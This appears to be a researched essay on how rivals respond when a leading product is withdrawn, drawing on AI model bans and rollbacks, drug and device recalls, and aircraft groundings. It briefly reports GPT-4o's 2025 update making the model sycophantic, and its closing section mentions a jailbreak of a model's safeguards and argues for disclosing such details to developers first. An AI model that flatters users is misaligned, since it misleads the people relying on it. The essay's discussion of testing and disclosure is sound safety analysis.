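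The Pentagon took far longer to change models than to change suppliers. It formally notified Anthropic in early March and allowed six months for the phase-out. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* noted that swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on them takes much longer. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). On 8 June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

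ChatGPT and Grok reached GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, only on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). For ChatGPT, this followed "months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). A large customer can therefore impose its own minimum testing time, even if the supplier is eager to move faster. But the Pentagon was testing whether the product suited its own needs, and had no particular reason to look for harm the model might do to people elsewhere.

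Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic by 10 September. He said relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading company changes so often. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), citing the BBC, reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the Pentagon stopped using Claude by early October, later than its end-of-August target.

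Even then, rivals couldn't be sure the ban would last. A federal judge in California ruled in August that the Pentagon's actions were illegal, and a month later an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in a separate case, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This uncertainty was a reason for rivals to sign contracts early, because a customer that has retrained its staff on a new model is less likely to switch back. It was a much weaker reason to release an untested model, since the Pentagon would spend months checking it anyway.

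### Features that the maker withdrew

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making images of people, after users found that it produced historically false pictures, such as German soldiers of the Second World War who were Black or Asian. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The rest of Gemini stayed available. The feature returned about six months later with a new image model, first for paying subscribers.

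Six months is long enough for a rival to change a release date, but a rival would have gained little by doing so, because customers who wanted pictures of people could already get them from OpenAI or Midjourney, and most people used Gemini for other things. The fault was also unusually easy to check for. A competitor could type the same requests into its own image generator in an afternoon, and this might leave no public trace.

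OpenAI's withdrawal was much shorter. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later. Because it restored the previous version, customers never lost the product, and rivals had no stranded users to serve.

The episode was more useful to rivals as information about testing. OpenAI said its standard tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically. It then promised to add such tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when other results were good.

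Any developer that trains a model on users' approval could make the same mistake, because people often approve of flattery. So this was closer to a shared technical fault than any of the outages or bans were. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models that summer, and Anthropic looked for sycophancy, among other things. But Anthropic's researchers had published a detailed study of sycophancy in 2023, so the company would quite possibly have run those tests even if OpenAI hadn't made its mistake.

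## Withdrawn drugs and recalled medical devices

Makers of drugs and medical devices have pulled products often enough for researchers to measure what competitors did next. Many of these removals lasted years, so competitors had time to change their product development as well as their advertising. The most relevant statistical evidence comes from devices. Three well-known cases, the painkiller Vioxx, the cholesterol drug Baycol and Philips's breathing machines, help explain it.

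### Thirteen years of device recalls

*Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (Ball, Macher and Stern, 2019) combines American records of device recalls and of applications to sell new devices from 2003 to 2015. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into narrow product types, such as coronary stents, and groups these into broad classes, such as cardiovascular devices. Devices of the same type do the same job, so a hospital can usually replace one with another.

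The study treats a company as a competitor if, within the past five years, it had applied to sell a device or recalled one in at least one of the same product types. It leaves out recalls for problems unlikely to harm anyone, such as minor labelling errors.

The outcome is the number of days between a company's applications. A device that closely resembles one already on sale counts as a minor innovation, which Ball and colleagues call "incremental", and goes through a fairly light review. A riskier or more novel device, such as a heart implant made of new materials, counts as a major innovation and normally needs clinical trials. The records contain 16,456 applications for minor innovations and 191 for major ones. On average, companies waited 160 days between minor applications and 641 days between major ones.

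Ball and colleagues then estimated how this wait, T, changed with R, the number of recalls in the previous two years. Leaving out the other terms, their equation is

ln(T) = a + β·ln(R)

If β is negative, companies apply sooner when there have been more recalls. The full version controls for lasting differences between companies and between product types, changes from year to year, and the number of recent applications by the company and its competitors.

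Guidant recalled several of its best-selling implanted defibrillators in 2005 after patients died. It didn't apply to sell another new defibrillator for six years. Its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, applied to sell new ones soon after the recall.

### How much sooner competitors apply

The July 2019 draft gives each estimate twice, once for a single extra recall and once for a rise of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the number of recalls typically varies.

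| Recalls in the previous two years | Minor innovations: one more recall | Minor innovations: one standard deviation | Major innovations: one more recall | Major innovations: one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own, same product type | 39 days later | 197 days later | 1,351 days later | 1,477 days later |
| Competitors', same product type | 0.1 days sooner | 13 days sooner | 29 days sooner | 335 days sooner |
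| Competitors', all types | 0.1 days sooner | 42 days sooner | No clear effect | No clear effect |

(The draft's text calls the 13 days a delay, but its table and the negative β behind it both show a speed-up.)

One competitor's recall makes almost no difference for minor innovations, because the 42-day figure describes a company whose competitors had 422 more recalls than the average of 345. For major innovations, one recall of the same type of device brings the next application forward by about a month, but this estimate is much less certain because there were so few major applications.

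The larger figures are also overstated, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. Ball and colleagues scaled the effect of a 1% rise in recalls linearly to a rise of more than 100%. Putting the whole rise into their equation shortens the wait for minor innovations by about 28 days instead of 42, and for major innovations by about 240 instead of 335. They themselves call the 1,477-day delay "quite large".

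A later version of the study, Stern's *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, gives smaller figures. It reports that a single recall slows a company's own new products by up to 43 days, which costs it more than $10 million in revenue. A one-standard-deviation rise in competitors' recalls speeds new products up by more than two weeks, but only at companies that sell many kinds of device and at publicly traded companies.

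This makes sense, because a large company can move engineers and money to wherever a competitor has run into trouble. But the July draft shows a clear difference between broad and narrow companies only for major innovations. For minor innovations of the same product type, β was nearly the same for broad companies (−0.054) and narrow ones (−0.046).

Other findings changed between drafts. In the January 2019 version, Ball and colleagues reported that the effect of competitors' recalls on minor innovations depended on the recalls' severity, not on whether they involved the same type of product. By July they were emphasising recalls within the same broad class. The study seems never to have been published in a journal. It isn't among the selected publications on Ball's staff page, *George Ball* (Kelley School of Business, edited May 2025).

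### What an earlier application leaves open

A company can apply sooner without testing less. It may have moved staff from another project, paid to run trials side by side, or stopped refining a device that was already safe enough. Ball and colleagues measured the time between one application and the next, so they couldn't see how much of it the company spent on testing.

The later version addresses the question more directly by checking whether devices submitted sooner after a recall turned out worse. Stern and her co-authors found no evidence that they did. This is mildly reassuring, but every device still had to pass FDA review, which could catch some effects of haste before they reached patients.

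Rising demand could also explain the link between recalls and faster applications. If doctors start using a certain kind of device much more, companies will develop new versions faster, and there will be more devices on the market to recall. The study's controls deal with part of this problem. Its check for reverse causation doesn't address the rest, because it covers only whether a company's own applications lead to its own later recalls.

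Finally, the FDA's definition of a recall includes repairs and corrections to products that stay on sale. Many of the recalls in the study may therefore have left few or no customers looking for a replacement. Competitors' response to the rare recall that leaves many customers without a product could be much stronger than the average effect.

### Vioxx and the drugs like it

The withdrawal of Vioxx left a large part of its market open. Vioxx was a COX-2 inhibitor, one of a class of painkillers that work no better than older anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen but are easier on the stomach. In 2004 the American market for the class was worth $5.5 billion and had only three products, Merck's Vioxx and Pfizer's Celebrex and Bextra.

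In 2000, a trial found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among people taking naproxen, an older drug. Many scientists thought naproxen might be protecting the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004, after another trial indicated that Vioxx itself raised the risk.

Pfizer moved quickly to reassure doctors and patients that Celebrex was safe. In October it also announced a large trial of the drug in arthritis patients with heart disease.

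The reassurance lasted eleven weeks, until 17 December, when researchers stopped giving Celebrex to about 2,000 people in a trial of whether it could prevent growths in the bowel. Serious heart problems, strokes or deaths from them had affected 1.0% of those on a placebo, 2.3% of those taking 400 milligrams a day and 3.4% of those taking 800. Pfizer stopped advertising Celebrex to the public within days, even though the usual dose for osteoarthritis was only 200 milligrams a day and another trial had found no clear increase in these problems.

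An advisory panel narrowly recommended keeping Bextra on the market in early 2005, but on 7 April the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw it, and Pfizer agreed. The FDA also put its strongest warning on Celebrex and told makers of older anti-inflammatory drugs to strengthen theirs. Pfizer had seemed certain to gain from Vioxx's removal, but within about six months it had lost one of its two competing products.

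The FDA wanted a long safety trial of Celebrex too. Pfizer paid for the trial, called PRECISION, which enrolled 24,081 arthritis patients at raised risk of heart disease and gave each one Celebrex, naproxen or ibuprofen. The results came out in November 2016. Among patients on Celebrex, 2.3% had died from heart disease or bleeding or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 2.5% on naproxen and 2.7% on ibuprofen. Celebrex was no more dangerous than the older drugs, at least at the moderate doses most patients took.

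That result is weaker than the size of the trial suggests, because more than two thirds of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug and there was no placebo group. Still, it is much better evidence than anyone had in 2004. Pfizer's first claim about Celebrex may have been roughly right for ordinary doses, but this evidence came twelve years later, long after the market had changed.

### Where the Vioxx prescriptions went

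*Drug withdrawals and the utilization of therapeutic substitutes* (Collins, Simon and Tennyson, 2013) measured what patients took in place of withdrawn drugs. It used quarterly records from 48 states and Washington, D.C., for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. The estimates adjust for earlier trends and for changes in who was insured.

| Drug or class | Change in prescriptions after Vioxx's withdrawal |
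|---|---|
| Celebrex | 16% higher |
| Bextra | 52% lower |
| All COX-2 inhibitors, including Vioxx | 27% lower |
| Older anti-inflammatory drugs | 9% higher |
| Other painkillers | 16% higher |

Pfizer gained on Celebrex but lost heavily on Bextra. These estimates run to the end of March 2005, so they include the bad news about Celebrex in December but not Bextra's withdrawal. Celebrex's gain was probably above the 16% average in the first weeks and below it later. After Bextra was withdrawn and Celebrex got its warning, Celebrex prescriptions fell by about 19%, which more than reversed the gain.

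In a national survey, only 12% of the 206 respondents who took Vioxx in 2004 took any COX-2 inhibitor in 2005. Even before the withdrawal, only 43% of those who took Vioxx in 2002 took a drug of this class the following year. So a rival that counted every Vioxx patient as a potential customer would have greatly overestimated how many it could gain.

Medicaid's yearly spending on COX-2 inhibitors fell by $424 million between 2004 and 2005, while its spending on the other three groups of painkillers in the study rose by only $78 million, which offset less than a fifth of the drop. A COX-2 prescription had cost about $99 and one for an older anti-inflammatory drug about $7, so a patient who switched to an older drug brought in far less revenue for its supplier.

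These totals also reflect Bextra's withdrawal and the new warnings, so Vioxx's withdrawal didn't cause the whole fall. Still, a product's removal may not give rivals much of an opening, because demand for it can shrink or move to something cheap, particularly when customers start to doubt that they needed the expensive version.

Collins and colleagues think some patients overreacted and gave up drugs that would have helped them. That is plausible for people at high risk of stomach bleeding. But returning to an older drug was sensible for a patient with a weak heart and a healthy stomach, given what doctors knew in 2005.

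### New COX-2 drugs at the FDA

When Merck withdrew Vioxx, two companies were trying to bring new COX-2 inhibitors to the American market. One was Merck, whose Arcoxia was more a successor to Vioxx than a rival. The other was the Swiss company Novartis, which made Prexige.

In October 2004, a month after the withdrawal, the FDA told Merck that it needed more evidence on Arcoxia's safety and effectiveness. Merck already had large trials under way. Their combined results, from almost 35,000 patients, showed about as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events with Arcoxia as with diclofenac, an older anti-inflammatory drug. Critics objected that diclofenac might itself be one of the riskier anti-inflammatory drugs for the heart. The FDA's advisers voted 20 to 1 against Arcoxia in April 2007, and the FDA rejected it that month.

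Novartis had also tested its drug, Prexige, in a trial of more than 18,000 patients, published in August 2004, just before Merck withdrew Vioxx. The FDA rejected Prexige in September 2007, but the Vioxx withdrawal was at most part of the reason, because Australia had taken Prexige off the market a month earlier after reports of severe liver damage.

Merck's experience with Arcoxia is more instructive for a company deciding how much to test. The extra evidence was not enough because the standard had changed. Before Vioxx's withdrawal, a new COX-2 inhibitor might have needed only to show that it was gentler on the stomach. Afterwards it had to offer enough benefit to justify a risk to the heart, which Arcoxia did not, and more testing could not change that. A developer in that position might do better to spend the money on a different product.

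### Baycol and Crestor

Baycol was a statin, a type of drug that lowers cholesterol. All statins can in rare cases cause muscle tissue to break down, which can destroy the kidneys, but Baycol caused this breakdown far more often than the others. By the time Bayer withdrew the drug on 8 August 2001, the FDA had received reports of 31 American deaths.

Within 24 hours of the withdrawal, Pfizer, Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb all increased sales visits to doctors to promote their own statins, and they kept this up for two to four weeks. Overton (2002) reports this in *The Serendipity of Unintended Experiments*, using doctors' daily reports of the visits.

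Rival drugmakers couldn't hire and train more salespeople that quickly, so they moved salespeople from other drugs. Pfizer cut sales visits for its blood-pressure drug Norvasc by 15% within two weeks, and Norvasc's share of the prescriptions doctors intended to write fell by 7%. Bristol-Myers Squibb cut promotion of its diabetes drug Glucophage XR by about a quarter, and that drug's share also fell by 7%.

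Overton helped found the company that sold these data and chose the two examples himself, so the 7% may not be typical. But the wider point is convincing. A rival that tries to win a removed product's customers has to take staff from other products, whose sales may then fall. An AI company that moves engineers or chips to an early release faces the same trade-off, and if it takes them from testing, people outside the company may suffer some of the harm.

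AstraZeneca applied to the FDA in June 2001 to sell Crestor, a new statin that was more powerful than its competitors. Baycol was withdrawn six weeks later. The timing looked very good for AstraZeneca, whose product was almost finished.

But in May 2002 the FDA asked for more safety data on Crestor. AstraZeneca ran further trials and dropped the highest dose, 80 milligrams, which had caused muscle and kidney problems in some patients. In August 2003, two years after Baycol's withdrawal, the FDA approved Crestor at doses of up to 40 milligrams, with safety data from more than 12,000 patients.

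The problems at 80 milligrams would have worried the FDA even without Baycol, so Baycol alone doesn't explain all 14 months. But it probably made the agency less willing to attribute a small number of muscle injuries to chance, because the agency had just seen what could happen when a powerful statin reached millions of people.

AstraZeneca evidently thought Crestor was ready in June 2001, since it had asked for permission to sell it. Without a regulator, it could have started selling the drug, including the 80-milligram dose, on the day Baycol was withdrawn. This is the clearest medical example of a review preventing a rival from filling a gap in the market with a product that needed more work.

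Suspicion of Crestor continued even after its approval. In November 2004, less than two months after Merck withdrew Vioxx, David Graham of the FDA named Crestor as one of several drugs whose place on the market should be reconsidered. Crestor was chemically unrelated to Vioxx. It stayed on sale and became one of the best-selling drugs in the world.

### Philips, ResMed and a shortage of chips

In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of ventilators and machines for treating sleep apnoea, a condition in which people repeatedly stop breathing at night. The foam that quietened the machines could break down, and patients might inhale the particles. ResMed, the main competitor, told customers its own machines were not affected.

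According to MedTech Dive's *6 ways the FDA can improve medical device recalls*, Philips had thousands of reports of problems with its machines before the recall and sent several of them to the FDA years late. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report such problems. A competitor watching the public record would therefore have had much less warning than the facts justified.

ResMed had an approved product, worried customers and a competitor that would be off the market for a long time, but a worldwide shortage of computer chips kept it from building enough machines to meet demand. It first expected the recall to add $300 million to $350 million in revenue in the year to June 2022, then cut that estimate to between $200 million and $250 million because it couldn't get the components.

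Releasing a new product was little help. ResMed began selling its next machine, the AirSense 11, in the United States two months after the recall, but it must have developed the machine well before then, and the machine also needed chips. A simpler version of the previous model helped more. ResMed introduced it in 2022 without the chip that sends a patient's data over the mobile network, so more patients got a machine, though doctors lost a convenient feature.

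A shortage like this removes most of the reason to rush testing. Skipping safety checks would not have helped ResMed sell more breathing machines, because it was already selling every one it could make. An AI company that has run out of computing power is in much the same position.

Philips's long absence also gave ResMed years to find more chips and keep the customers it won. In 2024 Philips agreed with the US government not to sell new sleep apnoea machines in the country until it had met a long list of conditions.

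### Promoting at once and testing for longer

Rivals began promoting their existing drugs within days of the Baycol and Vioxx withdrawals, while drugs still under review faced demands for more evidence. If this pattern is general, a removal should speed up rivals' marketing of existing products but slow the release of new ones that might share the fault.

The part about promotion is convincing, because sending a salesperson to a different doctor costs little and a company can reverse the decision a month later. But companies may sometimes promote their drugs defensively rather than out of confidence. *Pharmaceutical Product Recalls* points out that a recall can damage doctors' opinion of every drug in a category, so competitors may have to spend money defending the category before they can compete for its customers. They may even start before they know whether there will be a recall. Some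 of Pfizer's early effort for Celebrex was probably defensive.

The claim about new products is harder to establish. Crestor, Arcoxia and Prexige are three famous cases, and two of them had safety problems of their own. The device study seems to contradict the pattern, since companies applied sooner to sell major innovations when competitors had recalled the same type of device.

The kind of fault may explain the difference. Ball and colleagues argue that in an established type of device, a recall usually reflects one manufacturer's mistake and is weak evidence about whether the type works. Philips's foam fits that description. Heart attacks among people taking a COX-2 inhibitor could come from how the whole class acts on the body, which would be a problem for every company selling one. This explanation also fits Krieger's finding that drug companies often gave up projects after a competitor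 using the same technology failed.

Customers seem to draw a similar distinction. Collins and colleagues summarise earlier research on seven drug withdrawals between 1997 and 2001. In most cases, patients used less of the remaining drugs in the class. The exceptions were cholesterol and heartburn drugs, where the makers of the remaining drugs gained. The earlier researchers suggested that competitors gain when the withdrawn drug had a large market share, few substitutes and a fault that other drugs in its class did not share. Baycol's fault was mostly specific to Baycol, which may be why Pfizer's sales were so strong that August.

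Collins and colleagues also describe a study by Dranove and Olsen of 18 pieces of bad news about prescription drugs. Competitors' sales didn't change significantly, but their share prices fell, perhaps because investors expected stricter regulation. Zhipu's shares rose in June 2026, but an American export order was unlikely to lead to stricter rules in China.

There is little direct evidence that rivals test more. *Don't Throw the Baby Out With the Bathwater* (Akari, Chatterjee and Higgins, 2024) provides the best, examining what companies do when something goes wrong with a product after development. The affected companies spent more on research and invested more in the safety of their existing products. Their competitors appeared to learn from the episode and made similar investments. Products that received this money were more likely to win approval, and companies that spent it had fewer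 and milder problems later.

That is more hopeful than what the device study found, but both can be true. A company can speed up one new product while paying for more safety work on another, as Pfizer did when it promoted Celebrex and announced a heart trial within the same few weeks.

Akari and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the additional safety work did little to win back the demand lost to the original problem. If customers don't reward extra testing, a rival needs another reason to do it, such as smoother approval or fewer accidents. Drug companies can count on smoother approval because they can't sell a drug until the FDA agrees. In June 2026, approval was supposed to be voluntary for American AI companies, so they had less to gain from another month of tests.

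## Grounded aircraft and rockets

An aircraft maker, like a drug company, can't sell a new product until a regulator approves it. Designing an aircraft also takes years, and building enough of them takes years more. When an aircraft has been grounded, rival makers have therefore had little chance to release their own a few weeks early, but plenty of time to learn from what went wrong.

### What investigators found in the Comet

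The British company de Havilland built the Comet, the first jet airliner, which began carrying passengers for BOAC on 2 May 1952. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped flying the aircraft while de Havilland modified it. According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an account by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, the changes covered every cause the company could imagine, including engine fires and fatigue in the wings, but not fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the British authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

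Fatigue is the cracking of metal under a load it could easily bear once but not thousands of times. An airliner's cabin takes such a load on every flight, when the crew pressurises it. To test for fatigue, engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised the cabin. The cabin split at the corner of a window after about 3,060 flights, of which 1,230 were real and the rest simulated. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900.

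De Havilland had pressurised a section of Comet cabin about 18,000 times before it failed, and it lasted longer than the cabins that passengers flew in. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) gives at least part of the reason. The company had already used the same section for a strength test at twice the normal pressure, which permanently stretched the metal at the window corners and reduced the stress there in later tests.

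The inquiry held its hearings in public in October and November 1954. It found no negligence, because de Havilland had followed what engineers then considered good practice. Its report set out the company's tests and their weaknesses, Farnborough's findings, and the planned repairs, including thicker metal and new windows. Anyone could buy it for eight shillings. *Pressure-cabin Fatigue* (Walker, 1956), by Farnborough's head of structures, then described the test methods in an engineering journal.

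British rules changed too. The regulator announced during the hearings that makers of new airliners would need at least two airframes for testing, one for strength and one for fatigue. From July 1956, the fatigue test had to use a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests.

### How Boeing and Douglas tested their jets

Boeing was planning a jet airliner years before the Comet was grounded. It was showing airlines a design in August 1949, according to *The selling of the 707* (Vella, 1957). It began building a prototype in 1952 and flew it in July 1954, three months before the Comet hearings. Its American competitor Douglas had settled on the basic design of the DC-8 by mid-1953, according to the magazine *Airways*, but didn't commit to building it until June 1955. Fear of losing orders to Boeing explains that decision at least as well as the Comet's grounding does.

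Both companies tested whether a damaged cabin would tear open. Boeing dropped blades through pressurised sections of the 707's cabin and changed the design in response to the results, according to the archive Periscope Film's description of a company film from the mid-1950s. The first section blew open. The second, which had ties between the skin and the frame, also failed catastrophically. Boeing added straps to the third, then replaced some rivets with spot welds in the fourth, which held together after seven blades had gone through it.

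Boeing ran about 30 of these tests, according to Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish (2010), in *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety, Including a Compendium of Selected Structural Accidents*. Douglas tested more than 30 large curved panels for the DC-8, then drove a 15-inch blade into a full-size pressurised fuselage at six places. In one test, the blade cut through the skin, a frame and a stiffener, but the crack turned and the air escaped safely.

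The aim was a fail-safe structure, in which one part can break without destroying the aircraft. De Havilland had used a "safe-life" approach, which relies on repairing or replacing parts before they are likely to fail. A fail-safe design can be heavier and more complicated, but it gives some protection when the estimate of a part's life is wrong, as it was for the Comet.

The evidence that either company did extra tests because of the Comet is weaker. Tiffany and colleagues credit fail-safe design largely to the Comet accidents, but they were writing more than 50 years later and relied partly on personal files. The film's connection to the Comet comes from the archive's description, which dates the accidents to 1953. A Boeing or Douglas test plan from before April 1954 and a longer one from afterwards would be better evidence. Engineers had also begun to worry about cabin fatigue before the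 two crashes, and British officials had drafted a test with 10,000 pressurisations in October 1952. The Comet very probably led Boeing and Douglas to test more, but this evidence doesn't show how much more.

The tests did produce a stronger cabin. In 1970 a frame broke in an Aer Lingus 707, and the structure stopped the resulting crack after 40 inches. But in 1977 another 707, which had been subjected to harsher loads than Boeing used in its original fatigue test, lost part of its tail to fatigue and crashed. Testing for a competitor's well-known fault may do little to reveal other faults.

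### The race to replace the Comet

| Aircraft | First flight | First passenger service |
|---|---|---|
| Comet 4 | 27 April 1958 | 4 October 1958 |
| Boeing 707 | 15 July 1954 (prototype) | 26 October 1958 |
| Douglas DC-8 | 30 May 1958 | 18 September 1959 |

The Comet was out of airline service for four and a half years, yet BOAC flew a new version across the Atlantic three weeks before Pan Am started its 707 service. The Soviet Tu-104 had carried passengers since 1956, but few Western airlines could realistically buy it. Boeing and Douglas could not offer a replacement sooner because they had no finished jets to sell.

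There are some signs of haste near the end. In October 1957 Pan Am was expected to start flying the 707 early in 1959, but it started at least two months sooner. By then it had good reason to hurry, because BOAC was about to offer jet flights on the same route. If competition with the Comet affected the date, the Comet's approaching return probably mattered more than its absence.

Boeing was also competing with Douglas, which Vella estimated was at least six months behind on deliveries. But being first did not win Boeing every order. In October 1955 Pan Am ordered 25 DC-8s and only 20 707s, even though Boeing's prototype had been flying for over a year and Douglas had no aircraft to show. Because airlines could order years ahead, Douglas could win customers long before it could deliver. Douglas eventually built 556 DC-8s, while total Comet production, across all versions, was 114.

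### Airbus's full order book

Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. Software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, and American Airlines resumed passenger flights with it on 29 December.

Airbus already sold a direct competitor, the A320neo, so it looked certain to gain. But its factories were almost full.

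| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus net orders, all aircraft | 747 | 768 |
| Airbus deliveries, all aircraft | 800 | 863 |
| A320-family deliveries | 626 | 642 |
| Boeing 737 deliveries, all versions | 580 | 127 |

Boeing delivered 453 fewer 737s in 2019 than in 2018, while Airbus delivered only 16 more A320-family aircraft. Airbus was building about 60 a month and struggling to increase that rate. In October 2019 it cut its delivery target for the year from at least 880 aircraft to about 860, mainly because fitting the cabins of some A321s was taking too long.

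At the end of 2019, Airbus had 6,068 A320-family aircraft on order, more than nine years' production at that year's rate. An airline that gave up on the MAX and ordered from Airbus would ordinarily have had to wait behind those orders. Some airlines still wanted the MAX. In June 2019, while it was grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them.

Launching a new aircraft a few months early would mostly have brought Airbus orders that it couldn't fill for years, so in the single-company calculation g, the extra revenue available during the leader's absence, is close to zero. Airbus could still hope for better prices and long-term customers, but neither depended much on cutting a few weeks of testing.

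Then the pandemic removed much of the remaining demand. Airbus cut A320-family production to 40 a month in April 2020 and delivered only 566 aircraft of all kinds that year. Airlines were trying to postpone deliveries during the last eight months of the grounding, so Airbus had even less reason to hurry.

### Stricter approval after the MAX

Airbus announced the A321XLR, a longer-range version of the A321, three months after the MAX was grounded. Airbus had been working on the idea since at least 2018, partly to compete with a mid-sized aircraft that Boeing was considering, so the timing doesn't necessarily mean that it was taking advantage of Boeing's trouble.

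Regulators took longer to approve both companies' new aircraft. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that strengthened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers, and the European regulator, EASA, began checking more of Boeing's work itself instead of relying on the FAA.

| Aircraft | Original target | What happened | Causes besides stricter approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A321XLR | Service in 2023 | First delivery in October 2024 | Fuel-tank design, pandemic, shortages of parts |
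| Boeing 777X | First delivery in 2020 | In October 2025 Boeing moved the first delivery to 2027 | Engine wear, test failures, pandemic, a strike |

The Airbus A321XLR is the more useful case for a rival, since the 777X is Boeing's own plane. The A321XLR's extra fuel tank is part of the fuselage, below the passengers, and EASA wanted better protection against fire. Boeing had warned EASA about the tank in 2021. So a company whose product has been grounded can encourage regulators to look harder at its competitor's next one, and here Boeing had a reasonable safety argument.

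EASA would probably have questioned such an unusual tank even without the MAX crashes. The crashes may have made EASA less willing to accept Airbus's first answer, but no public record separates their effect from that of other factors.

The influence of the MAX is clearer for the 777X. In May 2021 the FAA refused to let Boeing begin an important stage of certification flights, citing incomplete data and an incident in which a test aircraft pitched without a command from the pilots. By then the FAA had lost much of its trust in Boeing. But stricter approval cannot explain the whole seven-year delay, because the 777X's engines also wore prematurely, its fuselage ruptured during a strength test on the ground in 2019, and engineers found cracked engine-mounting parts in 2024.

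### Five weeks without the DC-10

The grounding closest in length to Fable 5's removal involved the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. On 25 May 1979 an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 as it took off from Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. The FAA suspended the aircraft's certificate on 6 June and restored it 37 days later, on 13 July. Several European countries let their airlines resume DC-10 flights in June.

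Airlines with other large aircraft could carry some of the stranded passengers immediately, but manufacturers could do much less. Lockheed already sold a similar aircraft, the TriStar, and Boeing and Airbus had launched the 767 and A310 in July 1978. There is no good evidence that any of the three changed a product decision because of the grounding. It lasted five weeks, which was hardly long enough to negotiate an order, let alone redesign or certify an aircraft.

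The cause of the accident also gave other manufacturers little reason to redesign their aircraft. Tiffany and colleagues list it under maintenance damage, because mechanics had cracked the structure holding the engine while removing and refitting it. The lesson for other manufacturers was to check how airlines serviced their aircraft. Lockheed's TriStar benefited only briefly, if at all, and the company decided in 1981 to stop making it.

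### Challenger and Ariane

Before 1986 the American space shuttle competed with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites. The shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, and the remaining shuttles stayed on the ground until September 1988. In August 1986 President Reagan announced that the shuttle would stop launching commercial satellites, with a few exceptions, so most commercial customers lost access to it permanently.

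Arianespace, the company that sold Ariane launches, was the obvious choice for them. Its launches in February and March succeeded, but on 31 May the third-stage engine of another Ariane failed to ignite properly, and the rocket and its satellite were lost. A third stage had also failed the previous September.

Ariane did not fly again until 16 September 1987. Engineers spent much of those 15 months testing the engine and designing a stronger igniter. Arianespace kept the rocket grounded for this work even though its main competitor, the space shuttle, was unavailable to customers. There is no good evidence that it had rushed the May launch to win shuttle customers, though the earlier failure shows that the third stage was already a weak point.

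Arianespace could postpone many of its sales without losing them, because its customers had few alternatives. The American Titan and Delta rockets had also failed that spring, and American export rules kept most Western satellites off the Soviet Proton. An AI company that delays a release, by contrast, usually loses the sales it would have made during the delay.

Some customers switched from the shuttle to Ariane, which launched India's Insat-1C in July 1988 and Britain's military satellite Skynet 4B that December. In early 1989 Arianespace ordered 50 of its new Ariane 4 rockets, a model that European governments had approved in 1982. American companies didn't make their first licensed commercial launch into orbit until August 1989, partly because they had been winding down production of rockets that the shuttle was supposed to replace.

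### Airline shares after a crash

Crashes can also help or hurt other airlines. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, separated the two effects using share prices. They measured the abnormal return on each airline's shares, which is the change in price beyond what the wider market would predict, and compared it with how much the airline's markets overlapped with those of the airline that had crashed. In simplified form, the relationship is

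abnormal return = a + b × overlap

If passengers switch to direct competitors, b should be positive, and if they become afraid to fly with anyone, a should be negative. With invented values of −1% for a and 4% for b, an airline with an overlap of 0.5 would gain 1%, while one with an overlap of 0.1 would lose 0.6%. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both effects.

The effect on rivals also depends on the severity of the crash. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rival airlines' shares rose after accidents with few deaths but fell after large disasters. A frightening enough crash can apparently hurt competitors more than they gain from passengers who switch to them.

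Share prices are a rough guide to either effect. *Sentiment and stock prices* estimates that the whole stock market lost more than $60 billion on average after an aviation disaster, although the actual economic loss was at most $1 billion, and that prices recovered within two days. Some of the fall in rival airlines' shares may therefore reflect investors' mood rather than passengers' decisions. Airlines also normally keep flying after a crash, so these studies measure the effects of an accident rather than a removal.

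### From aircraft to AI models

A public investigation could help AI developers even more quickly than the Comet inquiry helped Boeing. A rival that knew exactly how someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards could have tried the same method on its own model that afternoon. Unlike a crash report, though, a detailed account of a jailbreak could help attackers. Investigators would do better to give the details to other developers first and publish them once the developers had fixed their models.

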